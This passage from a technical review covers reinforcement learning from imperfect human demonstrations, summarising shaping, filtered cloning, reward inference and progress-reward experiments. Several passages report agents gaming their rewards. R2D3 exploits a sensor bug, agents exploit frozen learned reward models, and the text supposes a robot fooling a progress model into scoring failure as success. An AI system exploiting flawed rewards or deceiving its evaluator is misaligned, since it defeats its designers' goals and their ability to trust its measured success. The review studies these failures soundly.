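The maximum runs over the recorded states s_d in which the demonstrator took action a, and Φ is zero if there are no such states. Each variable in the state, such as the angle of a pole, runs from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.2, an action the demonstrator took in exactly this state has a potential of 1. If the nearest state in which the demonstrator took the action is 0.5 away, the potential is 0.54, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.08. The agent can use Φ as its starting values, receive the matching shaping reward, or do both. Wiewiora and colleagues had already extended the shaping theorem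 to potentials that depend on the action.

The first test was a pole-balancing task. The demonstrator was a nearly optimal program that made a random move 5% of the time. With a recording of 128 steps, the shaped agent learned much faster than an agent without a recording. It also beat HAT, an earlier method that fits a decision tree to the recording and then gives the agent high starting values for the tree's choices. The recording was too short to produce a useful tree.

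With the longest recordings, of up to 4,096 steps, HAT and the decision tree on its own both beat shaping. Brys and colleagues attribute this to the random moves, which the tree smooths out but the potential does not. Because the potential is a maximum, one random move gives the wrong action a potential of 1 in that state, no matter how many correct moves surround it. At a rate of 5%, there are about six random moves in 128 steps and about 205 in 4,096, so a longer recording spreads misleading values over more of the task.

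The second test, on a version of Super Mario Bros., compared four demonstrators: a poorly trained program (962 points on average), a hand-written program that always moved right, sometimes running or jumping (1,250), a person (1,924) and a nearly optimal program (2,619). In each case, the agent learned from a single run. Shaping matched or beat the other methods with all four demonstrators. On its own, the decision tree did best when it copied the hand-written program and worst when it copied the person, even though the person had scored about 50% more. People react slowly and pause to assess the situation, so their actions are inconsistent from one moment to the next. A demonstrator's score is therefore a poor guide to how well a program can copy them. But Mario also earns points for coins along the way, so this test is less relevant to sparse rewards than the pole-balancing one.

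### Cloning only where the human did better

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, with 100 recordings that people had made in virtual reality. Their learner has two neural networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the value Q of an action in a state. For each update, the learner draws 1,024 steps from its own experience and 128 from the recordings. It then does the following for each recorded step:

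1. The actor proposes its own action for the recorded state.
2. The critic estimates the value of that action and of the human's action.
3. If the human's action has the higher value, the update moves the actor's choice towards it.
4. Otherwise, the cloning loss for that step is zero.

Nair and colleagues call this rule the Q-filter. LOGO reduces the demonstrator's influence everywhere at once, whereas the Q-filter removes it state by state.

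Suppose a person drops a block and has to pick it up again, as happened in some of the recordings. The reward is 1 for a finished tower, and the discount factor is 0.98. After the drop, the person needs 50 steps to finish the tower, but a careful placement would have finished it in 10. An accurate critic would value the drop at 0.98^49, or about 0.37, and the careful placement at 0.98^9, or about 0.83. An untrained actor almost never finishes a tower, so the value of its own action is close to zero and the filter lets it copy the drop. Once the actor has learned the careful placement through practice, its own action has a value of about 0.83, and the filter stops it from copying the drop.

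The filter can therefore discard a mistake only after the agent has found something better and the critic has learned its value. When rewards are sparse, the critic is least reliable at the start of training, which is also when the agent most needs guidance. In the corridor, the critic values every turn at zero until it has seen a reward, so the filter rejects the person's correct turns along with the wrong one. A successful recording would solve this problem because the critic could learn from the reward at its end, but recordings of the person who errs at junction 12 contain no reward.

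Nair and colleagues partly avoid the problem with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever it ended. In a task where the arm slides a puck to a target, only 7 of the 100 recordings succeeded, but relabelling gave the agent rewards in the other 93.

The table shows how often each method stacked all the blocks. The first block was already in place, so a tower of six needed five placements. The sparse reward required a complete tower, while the stepwise reward depended on how many blocks were in place. Every method that involved practice used hindsight replay.

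| Blocks and reward | Filtered cloning with practice | The same, with some episodes starting from recorded states | Cloning alone | Cloning, then practice | Practice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 65% | 0% |
| 3, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 4, sparse | 1% | 54% | – | – | – |
| 4, stepwise | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5, stepwise | 49% | 50% | – | – | – |
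| 6, stepwise | 4% | 32% | – | – | – |

Cloning followed by practice did no better than cloning alone. The actor started with a reasonable policy but the critic started with random values, and updates based on those values destroyed the policy almost immediately.

Without the cloning loss, an agent that replayed the recordings took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks and never succeeded with taller towers. With four blocks, it learned to add one block and stop, because trying to add another might knock down the one it had placed.

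The evidence for the filter itself is weaker. Without it, the agent learned more slowly with three blocks, but results with taller towers were mixed. Nair and colleagues suggest that the stepwise reward made the agent less dependent on the recordings for those taller towers. They had also discarded more than half of their recordings because the tower fell over, so the filter was not tested on the worst human errors. Each method was also run only five times with three blocks, twice with four or five, and once with six.

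### The share of human data

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019), in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, trained their agent, R2D3, with the same form of Q-learning on the recordings and on its own experience, without a cloning loss. R2D3 draws each item in a training batch from the recordings with probability ρ, and from its own experience otherwise.

Replaying a successful recording can steer the agent because the recording contains the reward, and Q-learning passes the reward's value back along the recorded route. After 20 start-to-finish replays of a correct recording, the agent in the corridor would give every correct turn a positive value and could walk straight to the reward. Replaying a recording that ends in the side passage would leave every value at zero.

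The tests took place in a simulated 3D world where the agent had to use objects to reach a large apple. In Baseball, for example, it had to find a bat, knock a ball off a stand and carry the ball to a sensor that opened a door. Colours, positions and other details changed with every attempt, so repeating a recorded sequence of actions was unlikely to work. Three people recorded a total of 100 demonstrations for each task.

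R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and matched or beat the average human demonstration on four of them. It needed billions of steps. Three other methods learned none of the tasks: a cloned policy, R2D3 without the demonstrations, and DQfD, an earlier demonstration method whose network has no memory.

To find the best share of human data (ρ), Gulcehre and colleagues trained 120 agents, running each combination of four values of ρ and six tasks five times. A ρ of 1/256 worked best on four tasks, and the choice made little difference on the other two. R2D3 trains on batches of 32 sequences, so this amounts to one recorded sequence in every eight batches, whereas DQfD's usual share of a quarter would put eight in every batch. A very small amount of human data let the agent learn where it would otherwise have failed completely, but adding more often made the results worse. Gulcehre and colleagues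 suspect that with a larger share the agent fits the recordings too closely and generalises poorly.

Results on one task hint that human error can hinder learning, though the researchers did not set out to study this. Only 54% of the recordings of Throw Across, one of the two unsolved tasks, were successful. After the researchers added 30 more recordings, the agent solved the task in every run. The extra recordings may have helped by adding successes or by adding variety.

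An agent trained this way can also find solutions that nobody showed it. In one task, the demonstrators stacked two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a sensor and kept a door open. R2D3 instead found a bug that kept the sensor active after the block had moved away. When the researchers fixed the bug, the agent learned to stack the blocks. Exploiting the bug had earned the true reward, and replaying demonstrations does not change the agent's objective, which the designer still sets.

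### Recorded states as starting points and goals

Starting the agent from states near the end of a recording reduced the number of attempts needed in the corridor from a million to about 40. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) started every episode of the Atari game from a state in one human recording. The agent learned only from the game's own rewards, without imitating the player. It scored 74,500 points, more than any previously published result.

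On a toy task, Salimans and Chen found that the running time of standard methods grows exponentially with the number of states between rewards, while that of their method grows quadratically. In the corridor, growth is quadratic because the number of attempts is proportional to the number of junctions and the attempts get longer as the starting point moves back. With 20 junctions, the 20 successful attempts take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps and about 20 failures take one step each, for a total of about 230. With 40 junctions, the total is about 860, nearly four times as many.

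The block-stacking results suggest that starting some episodes from recorded states is most useful when the task is long. It raised success with six blocks from 4% to 32%, but lowered success with three blocks from 99% to 89%. Nair and colleagues explain that it gives the agent too much practice at the late stages and inflates its value estimates, which can hurt performance when the agent would have learned the whole task anyway.

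With a physical robot, resetting to a recorded state would mean reproducing every joint's position and velocity. Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, therefore make the agent travel to the recorded states itself. Their method, Cago, starts each episode from the beginning of a recording and works as follows:

1. It counts how often the agent has come close to each state in the recording.
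2. It finds the latest state that the agent has reached at least a set number of times, such as 200.
3. It picks a goal at random from the states around that one, within 10% of the recording's length in either direction.
4. The agent heads for the goal, and a policy cloned from the recordings takes over for the rest of the episode.

As the agent improves, its goals move towards the end of the recording. It also learns a model of the environment from these episodes and practises inside that model. With ten recordings per task, Cago learned to push a bottle with a stick in 99% of test attempts, against 68% for Dreamer, the learning algorithm it builds on. It lifted a nut off a peg in 80% of attempts, against 2% for Dreamer.

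Duan and colleagues also tested poor demonstrations by replacing the demonstrator's action with a random one 20% of the time. Success at pushing the bottle fell from 99% to 96%, but success with the nut rose from 80% to 96%, perhaps because the detours showed the agent more of the space around the task. In another test, deleting 20% of the recorded observations changed success by at most six percentage points. Cago also still performed well when half the recordings were failures, while several other methods got much worse.

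The researchers explain this by saying that Cago uses recordings only as a source of goals and never imitates them. That is not quite right, because the policy that takes over after each goal is trained to imitate the recordings, and they found it crucial in their own tests. The researchers had also created the errors by adding random noise. If the errors had been consistent, such as the wrong turn at junction 12, the agent would have worked its way along the recording and then practised reaching the side passage.

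### Replacing an expert with a person

Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested replacing a programmed expert with a person. In their task, two simulated agents attached to a ball must guide it through a narrow corridor without touching the walls. Each attempt lasts 200 steps, and the score drops by one for every step on which the ball is not yet near the goal, so the worst score is −200.

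One person cannot easily steer two agents at once. The demonstrator therefore controls one agent while a clone trained on the recordings so far controls the other, and then they swap. Afterwards, three methods learn from the same recordings:

- Plain replay initially takes half of each batch from the recordings and reduces that share to zero during training.
- Scheduled cloning adds a cloning loss that fades on a fixed timetable.
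- IBMARL keeps the clone active during training. For each agent, the clone and the learner both propose an action, and critics usually select the one with the higher value. A cloning penalty also pulls the learner towards the clone's action, and it is stronger where the critics prefer that action.

The penalty in IBMARL is a gradual version of the Q-filter, but it acts on states that the learner visits, including ones no human has visited, whereas the Q-filter acts on states in the recordings.

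The table gives the average final scores over five runs, with standard errors.

| Method | Programmed expert | Human | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, without practice | −137.5 ± 1.8 | −143.4 ± 0.8 | −5.9 |
| Plain replay | −85.9 ± 8.1 | −132.9 ± 26.6 | −47.0 |
| Scheduled cloning | −111.2 ± 4.9 | −109.4 ± 6.8 | +1.8 |
| IBMARL | −68.9 ± 0.7 | −87.7 ± 3.2 | −18.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that inconsistent human recordings hurt plain replay more than IBMARL, because IBMARL follows the clone only where the critics still rate its actions above the learner's. This mechanism is plausible, but the results only weakly support it. Plain replay's 47-point drop has a standard error of about 28 points because its runs with human recordings varied so much. The drop is 28 points larger than IBMARL's, a difference of only about one standard error. Scheduled cloning did not get worse with human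 recordings, even though it has no critic to screen out human mistakes.

The experiment also had only one human demonstrator, who was one of the authors. This person recorded 24 episodes, twice as many as the programmed expert, but only 13 of the 24 reached the goal. The two sets of recordings differ in size, success rate and consistency, so it is unclear which of these affected the scores. The firmer result is that IBMARL had the best average with both demonstrators. With the human demonstrator, it overtook the clone after an average of 123,000 steps, while the other two methods needed more than 280,000.

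Tests with programmed experts suggest that agents can learn from even a poor demonstrator. In a task where three agents lift a beam with a package on it, the expert succeeded in 37% of attempts and a policy cloned from it in 29%. IBMARL reached 42%, while plain replay never succeeded and scheduled cloning rarely did. In a simpler task, where agents could find their goals by exploring, plain replay finished slightly ahead of IBMARL.

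### Physical robots

*Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* presents TIGER, in which a clone predicts the next short stretch of a robot hand's movement every few steps. The end of that stretch becomes the hand's target. The agent receives a small reward for each step that brings the hand closer to the target and a penalty for moving away. Like SQIL, TIGER uses a reward but fits the behavioural reading of demonstrations.

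The shaping theorem doesn't cover this guidance reward, because the target keeps changing. TIGER instead limits the reward so that its total over a failed attempt is at most about two-thirds of the reward for success.

Tests of TIGER on a real robot arm covered three tasks. With ten recordings for each, it learned to pick up a block in about 8,000 steps and to open a drawer in about 7,000, while the other methods needed about 12,000. In the third task, the robot had to pick up an object and insert it into a slot in a disk. The disk stood still in all 50 recordings but rotated in the final test. After about three hours of practice on gradually harder versions of the task, the robot succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 10% for the clone. IBRL, the single-robot method that IBMARL extends, reached 77.5% in the better of its two runs. Each method had only two runs, so the trained agent's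 lead over IBRL is uncertain, but its lead over the clone is large.

The designers also compared, in simulation, recordings by one proficient person with slower, less consistent recordings by several people. On a precise insertion task, the recordings by several people slowed learning slightly, but the agent still performed well in the end. The designers acknowledge that a systematically wrong clone could still mislead the agent.

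A person can also correct the robot while it practises. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, which learns from initial recordings and from moments when a person takes over the controls. Several papers from 2026 try to improve on it. Liu et al. object to the amount of labour it requires, because someone has to be ready to intervene throughout training. They list several situations that call for a person, including incorrect value estimates that keep sending the arm away from its target and obstacles that the arm might hit or get stuck on.

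A correction shows when the person thought the robot was going wrong, which an ordinary recording does not. *ReF-HIL* (2026) criticises methods that only add corrections to the replay data, because they make no explicit use of that judgement. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that when a person rescues a failing attempt and it succeeds, a method that treats every step alike can give credit to the mistakes the robot made before the rescue.

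*GAINS* (2026) notes that earlier methods assume people's corrections are reliable, whereas real ones are often late, inconsistent or noisy. It adds that ConRFT, a robot-learning method that keeps a cloning loss throughout practice, depends more heavily on the quality of the human's recordings. This fits the reasoning behind the Q-filter, which is meant to let the agent outperform its demonstrator.

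### Which information helped

Most of these experiments compare how fast agents learn or how well they perform after training. Faster learning shows that the recordings helped, but not which information in them the agent used. For example, a successful recording of the corridor contains the turns taken, the places visited and a reward at the end. Cloning can use the turns, a designer can use the places as starting points, and replay can pass the reward back along the route. Each of these greatly reduces the million attempts that random play needs.

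Removing one component of a method at a time helps narrow down why demonstrations help. When Nair and colleagues removed the cloning loss, which trains the agent to match the recorded actions, but kept the replay, learning took twice as long. The cloning loss therefore added something that replay did not. This result doesn't show whether the agent learned a useful arm movement or learned that a gripped block moves with the hand.

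What agents do before they succeed is more informative. Gulcehre and colleagues examined five agents trained with recordings and five trained without them after 500 million steps of Baseball. None of the ten had earned a reward in 200 test episodes, but those trained with recordings were picking up the bat and raising it, which the others rarely did. The recordings had steered those agents' exploration well before they could complete the task.

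A second task, Push Blocks, shows the limits of this steering. The agent has to push a block into a recess to open a door, and the block's colour must match a sensor. Pushing in the wrong block makes the task impossible to finish. After 12 billion steps, agents trained with recordings were pushing blocks into the recess fairly often but had not yet learned to choose the matching colour, even though every successful recording showed a person choosing a matching block. Rewards began to drive their learning only after about 20 billion steps.

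## Experiments that infer a reward from demonstrations

With a reward inferred from the Push Blocks recordings, the agents might have learned sooner that a matching block is worth more than any other. Experiments that infer a reward from demonstrations test whether the inferences are accurate enough to speed up learning, and how much damage they do when they are wrong.

### The same recordings read in two ways

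Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two readings directly by giving the same recordings to methods of both kinds. Their own method has three steps:

1. A person performs the task ten times, and the designer keeps only the states.
2. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm looks for a reward of the form R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …, where each f is a feature of the state, such as a position. It picks weights w that give high scores to states like the recorded ones.
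3. A standard learning algorithm practises the task with the environment's reward plus a shaping reward computed from R.

The third step has a static and a dynamic version. The static version uses R as the potential, so moving from s to s′ gives a reward of γR(s′) − R(s). The dynamic version trains a second learner on the reward −R and uses its values as the potential. Suppose R is 1 everywhere along a long recorded route and γ is 0.9. The static version gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for each step along the route, so the agent gains only by getting onto the route. In the dynamic version, the second learner's values settle at −10, and each step gives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, which equals R. Suay and colleagues state that neither version changes the best policy.

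They compared both versions with similarity shaping and HAT, two methods that use the recorded actions. One test was a maze in which the agent lost 1 point for each step and 10 for hitting a wall, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. One of the researchers recorded ten routes of 328 to 353 steps, about twice as long as the routes the best agents found. The other was Super Mario, on randomly generated levels where the agent earned 1,024 points for finishing and smaller rewards along the way.

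| Method | Maze: episodes to beat the human | Maze: total reward | Mario: episodes to beat the human | Mario: total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recordings | 110 | −151,526 | 11,000 | 20.1 million |
| Inferred reward, static | 90 | −93,592 | 10,000 | 22.3 million |
| Inferred reward, dynamic | 115 | −113,689 | 4,000 | 25.7 million |
| Similarity shaping | 136 | −159,635 | 12,000 | 22.3 million |
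| HAT | 135 | −150,141 | never | 13.3 million |

The behavioural methods started better in the maze. HAT scored −165 in its first episode and similarity shaping −324, against −3,730 for the agent without recordings. But because every step loses a point, the demonstrated actions soon looked worse than untried ones, and both agents left good routes to explore. The static version had the worst start, at −7,973, and then learned fastest. This may be because the recordings contained only two features, horizontal and vertical position. A weighted sum of these can express little more than a slope towards one corner. Following that slope leads an agent into walls at first, but it also gives a direction everywhere in the maze, including places no recording covers.

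In Mario, only the dynamic version clearly beat similarity shaping. Suay and colleagues report that the static version did too, but their own statistical test shows no difference in total reward (p = 0.98). They suggest that a simple weighted sum of Mario's 27 state variables fits some parts of the game badly, and that the second learner compensates for this. Longer recordings also raised the dynamic agent's total reward, but not its final score. The study supports inferring a reward from demonstrations, but it did not compare good demonstrators with bad ones.

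### Learning a reward without seeing the score

Suay and colleagues' agents always received the true reward as well. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, took it away. Their agents played nine Atari games without access to the score and learned from an expert game tester's recordings and from judgements about short clips of play:

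1. The agent clones the recordings and then plays the game.
2. An annotator looks at pairs of clips from its play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A neural network called the reward model learns to assign a reward to each moment of play so that the preferred clips have higher totals. If the totals are r₁ and r₂, it assumes that the annotator prefers the first clip with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), a version of the Boltzmann model.
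4. The agent trains on the reward model's output, with a cloning loss on the recorded actions. New clips then go to the annotator, and the cycle repeats.

In most runs, the annotator was a program that consulted the true score.

In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues used the recordings as evidence about reward as well as to influence the agent's behaviour. They paired clips of the agent's early play with random clips from the recordings and automatically labelled the human's clip as better. These labels are most useful when rewards are sparse. Two clips of a beginner playing Montezuma's Revenge usually both contain no reward, so the annotator has no preference and the reward model learns little.

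Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, another game that is hard to explore. With recordings and automatic labels, the agent reached about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, against 4,640 for a similar agent trained on the true score. In Private Eye, it reached 52,000, against 42,500 with the true score. Without the automatic labels, training on comparisons in Private Eye made the agent worse than a clone.

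The automatic labels assume that the person plays better than the beginner in every clip. In Breakout, the labels lowered the agent's score. The expert averaged only 38 points and never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball behind them. In Enduro, a racing game in which the expert was also weak, the agent did worse with recordings than without them. Gradually removing the cloning loss helped in Enduro but lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

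### Exploiting the learned reward

Ibarz and colleagues then took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the original agents. The reward model's ratings of their play kept rising while their true scores collapsed.

The agents had found behaviour that the model rewarded too highly. Ibarz and colleagues trace part of the problem to timing, because a preference between two clips doesn't show which moment made one of them better. In the key room, a model might give its reward slightly too early, when the agent reaches for the key. The agent could then earn that reward repeatedly by reaching out and pulling back.

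This kind of exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen. In the original runs, any trick that became common soon appeared in the clips, and the annotator could mark it as bad. The reward model therefore needed continued correction, which a fixed set of recordings cannot provide.

Human annotators introduced errors of their own. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so it was sometimes worth losing the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that this created "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. About 5% to 10% of the labels were simply mistakes, which did little harm in most games but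 considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Learning how the demonstrator errs

When no annotators are available to correct a reward model, an alternative is to learn how the demonstrator makes mistakes and allow for them when inferring the reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this on simulated people who walk around small grids in which seven squares carry a reward or a penalty. Some were short-sighted, some were tempted by nearby rewards, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Each kind also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann model.

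Shah and colleagues modelled a person's planning with a neural network that predicts the person's actions from a map and a reward. They trained this planner on 7,000 examples of a person's behaviour for which the rewards were known. They then held the planner fixed and adjusted the reward on each of 1,000 new maps until the predicted actions matched the person's. A second method, which used no known rewards, started with a planner trained to act perfectly and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

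The table shows how much of the available true reward an agent earned by planning perfectly for the inferred reward. The first four methods use the neural network. The exact planner plans nearly perfectly using equations and does not learn the person's errors.

| Demonstrator | Assume perfection | Assume Boltzmann noise | Learn planner, some rewards known | Learn planner, no rewards known | Exact planner |
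|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% | 97.5% |
| Noisy | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Noisy and tempted | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

Among the network methods, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. But with a perfect demonstrator, replacing the network with exact equations raised the result from 86.9% to 98.1%. The network only approximates planning. It updates its values ten times, and each update passes information only between nearby squares, so it may miss the effect of a distant reward on a 14-by-14 grid. When the planner is fixed, only the reward can change to fit the person's behaviour, so the network's mistakes cause errors in the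 inferred reward.

Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the person's errors. That seems too strong, because learning the planner gained about 10 percentage points on average over assuming Boltzmann noise, and the network lost about 11 points with the perfect demonstrator. The exact planner did beat the learned one for all six demonstrators without noise, including those with systematic errors. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming perfection works well there because the person still ends up at the best square, and the agent only needs to know which square that is. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner often failed badly, and overall it averaged well below the learned planners.

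Another test illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. When the planner and rewards were learned together from a perfect demonstrator, without first training the planner to act perfectly, the agent earned only 2.6% of the available reward. Yet this version predicted the demonstrator's actions on new maps more accurately than the version with that initial training (72.4% against 63.6%). The learned planner and rewards together fitted the demonstrator's behaviour, but the rewards were useless as a guide to what the demonstrator wanted.

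### Repairing the recordings first

A designer who knows what a correct attempt looks like can repair the recordings before inferring a reward from them. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair*, Puranic, Baras and colleagues (2026) write the rules in a formal language, for instance that a robot must reach the goal, stay there and never touch an obstacle. If a recording breaks a rule, an optimiser searches for a nearby path of the same length that satisfies all the rules and fits a rough model of how the robot moves.

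The repaired paths then provide a potential. If d is the distance from the robot to the nearest repaired position, the potential is

Φ = α exp(−d) − β if d is greater than a threshold, and α exp(−d) otherwise

In the robot tests, α was 0.4 and β was 0.2, so the potential is 0.4 on a repaired path and about −0.05 at a distance of 1, if that is beyond the threshold. Because the potential is the same all along a path, it draws the robot towards the path but doesn't show which way to go along it, which the robot has to learn from the task reward.

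In a grid world, an agent with this potential learned faster than one with only a sparse reward, especially on larger maps. In a simulated navigation task, the recordings came from an agent that had never been penalized for hitting obstacles, so they had a systematic fault. After the recordings were repaired, they helped two robots reach their goals in every test, with 47% lower obstacle costs than robots trained on an expert-designed reward. With a single robot, the costs were similar.

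These results don't show how much the repair contributed, because none of the comparisons used unrepaired recordings. The task reward in the proposed method also came from a program that scored the robot against the same formal rules, and the demonstrators were programs, not people. Repair also requires knowledge that a designer may lack. To correct the wrong turn at junction 12, the optimiser would need a map of the corridor, and a designer with that map would not need a demonstration.

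### Progress rewards for robots

Much recent robotics research tries to infer only how far a task has progressed, not what the person wants. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a success signal at the end doesn't show whether the robot is advancing, standing still or undoing earlier work. The simplest way to train a progress model is to label each image with the fraction of the recording that has elapsed, so an image halfway through gets 0.5.

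Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, object that a robot can lose progress while elapsed time keeps increasing. If it drops a cup halfway through a recording, a model trained with elapsed time as the label may reward the drop. Nobody can say exactly how much progress the drop undoes, but it clearly undoes some. The team therefore uses elapsed time only for recordings that go smoothly. For the others, annotators mark where the robot stalls, loses progress or recovers, and the training penalises the model unless it scores the dropped cup below both the cup before the drop and the cup after recovery.

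Nie and colleagues tested the resulting rewards as shaping potentials on 40 simulated tasks, starting from a pretrained robot policy. In one group of ten tasks, the success rate was 66% with the sparse reward alone. Their method, Event2Reward, raised it to 76%, while two earlier progress models, Robometer and Robo-Dopamine, lowered it to 56% and 64%. A poor potential can therefore slow learning in practice as well as in theory. In the group of longer tasks, all three models helped, and Event2Reward raised the success rate from 27% to 55%.

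In separate tests on four of the longer tasks, adding comparisons around stalls and setbacks raised average success over the course of training from 19.6% to 36.7%. Adding judgements about which whole attempt was better made no difference. This suggests that information about when a mistake happened helps a progress model more than information about the overall quality of the attempt. Even so, for setbacks from which the robot never recovered, the improved model got the direction of progress right in only 54% of comparisons, up from 42%.

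Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, argue that learned progress rewards suit pretrained robots but work poorly when a robot learns from scratch. Their method, VLMeg, uses a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) only to judge whether the task is complete. VLMeg beat five methods based on progress or trajectory rewards on all 12 simulated tasks. But it also gives the agent a dense reward for following a generated video of the task, so the results are not clear evidence against dense rewards.

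### States the demonstrator never visited

The main advantage of an inferred reward over a cloned policy is that it can guide an agent in states the demonstrators never visited. But the reward model is also most likely to be wrong in those states, and an agent that searches for high rewards tends to find the errors.

In tests of VLMeg on a task where a robot closes a tap, the vision-language model correctly judged success in every image where the arm was close to its position in the expert video. When the arm was somewhere else, the model recognised only 20% of the successes.

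*Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits the reward in unfamiliar states. Its model divides a task into stages and scores progress within each one. If an image looks too different from the recordings, the model resets to the first stage or sets progress within the stage to zero. This makes errors in the reward harder to exploit, but it also gives up some of the guidance that makes an inferred reward more useful than a cloned policy. The paper reports higher success rates than several other methods on 14 simulated tasks, with 30 expert recordings for each.

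### Keeping the true reward

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that the form of a progress reward matters, in *Robo-Dopamine*. They trained a progress model on about 3,400 hours of video and adapted it to each new task with one human demonstration. An obvious way to use such a model is to reward the robot with the change in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose a robot is holding a plug just above a socket, at a progress of 0.9. Inserting the plug would raise progress to 1, for a reward of 0.1, but dropping it would lower progress to 0.3, for a reward of −0.6. Unless the robot can recover from a drop, trying to insert the plug is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than six times in seven. Otherwise, the robot gets more reward by holding the plug above the socket forever.

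Tan and colleagues instead add the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward of 1 for success. With γ = 0.99, a robot that waits in a state where Φ = 0.9 loses 0.009 per step, and if it waits forever, it loses all the shaping reward it earned by getting there. Without this form of shaping, average success on three real tasks fell from 85% to 41%, and the robots stalled in nearly finished states. With it, robots succeeded in 95% of attempts across eight real tasks, compared with 68% for a method with a sparse reward. In simulation, the final difference was only about one percentage point (81.0% compared with 79.9%), though the robots with the progress reward learned faster.

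However, Robo-Dopamine's reward for success also depends on the progress model. To avoid having a person watch every attempt, the system counts an attempt as successful whenever estimated progress reaches 0.95. The shaping theorem then preserves the best policy under that criterion, even where the model's estimates are wrong. In a separate test on 180 real attempts at three tasks, the model classified the outcome correctly in 167. A robot that learned to make an unfinished task look complete to the model would receive the full reward for failing.

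An independent success signal, such as a sensor in the socket, would remove that loophole, but only after the robot had made enough attempts for the signal to correct its behaviour. In the corridor, an agent that follows a misleading inferred reward might never reach the true reward. The inferred reward is therefore safest when used as a potential on tasks where the agent already succeeds occasionally. The risk is greatest on very sparse tasks, where designers most want help.

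## Experiments that take causal knowledge from a demonstration

A mistaken belief about cause and effect is easier to catch than a misleading reward, because the agent can often test the belief without earning any reward. In the key room, it can pick up the key and check whether the door will then open. Torrey built a learning method called Reasoning from Demonstration (RfD) on this idea.

### From a recording to a plan

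RfD works from the designer's descriptions of the objects in the task, the events that can involve them and the regions the agent can move between, rather than from raw images. In the key room, the objects would include the key and the door, and the events would include both the agent touching the key and the door becoming openable.

The agent uses the recording to form hypotheses that one event causes another. It adds a hypothesis when the events it observes fit it, and rejects it when later experience contradicts it. In the key room, the two important hypotheses are that touching the key makes the door openable and that touching the openable door brings success. If a lamp happens to come on just as the person lifts the key, the agent can also form the false hypothesis that the lamp unlocks the door. It could reject this hypothesis after the lamp came on during practice and the door stayed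 locked.

The agent then reasons backwards from success to find its current objective:

1. Touching the openable door causes success, but the door is not openable yet.
2. Touching the key makes the door openable, and the agent can do that now, so the key becomes the objective.
3. Once the agent has touched the key, the same reasoning makes the door the objective.

If someone leaves the door open overnight, the agent can skip the key altogether, whereas a cloned policy might still go and fetch it.

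A plan of this kind doesn't include the movements needed to carry it out, so the agent learns them by reinforcement learning. It rewards itself for getting closer to the current objective, which gives it feedback even while the environment's reward is zero. When the objective is in another region, the agent uses a map of the regions to break the journey into shorter ones.

The agent learns about dangers, such as the skull in Montezuma's Revenge, from its own failures and handles them with separate risk policies. It can then learn to dodge the skull once and use that skill whether it is heading for the key or the door, instead of learning it again in each objective's policy.

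Separate objectives reduce the practice an agent needs for the same reason that starting from the end of a recording does. The number of attempts needed to find the key is added to the number needed to find the door, rather than multiplied by it. Unlike that method, RfD doesn't need to reset the task to a recorded state. Rewards for getting closer to each object can reduce the search further, because the agent no longer has to find the object by chance.

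### Finding subtasks from statistics

Torrey compared RfD with an imitation learner and with ADA, a method that divides a task into subtasks without looking for causes. *Automatic Task Decomposition and State Abstraction from Demonstration* (Cobo, Isbell and Thomaz, 2012) introduced ADA, which looks for points in a task where the demonstrator starts paying attention to something else.

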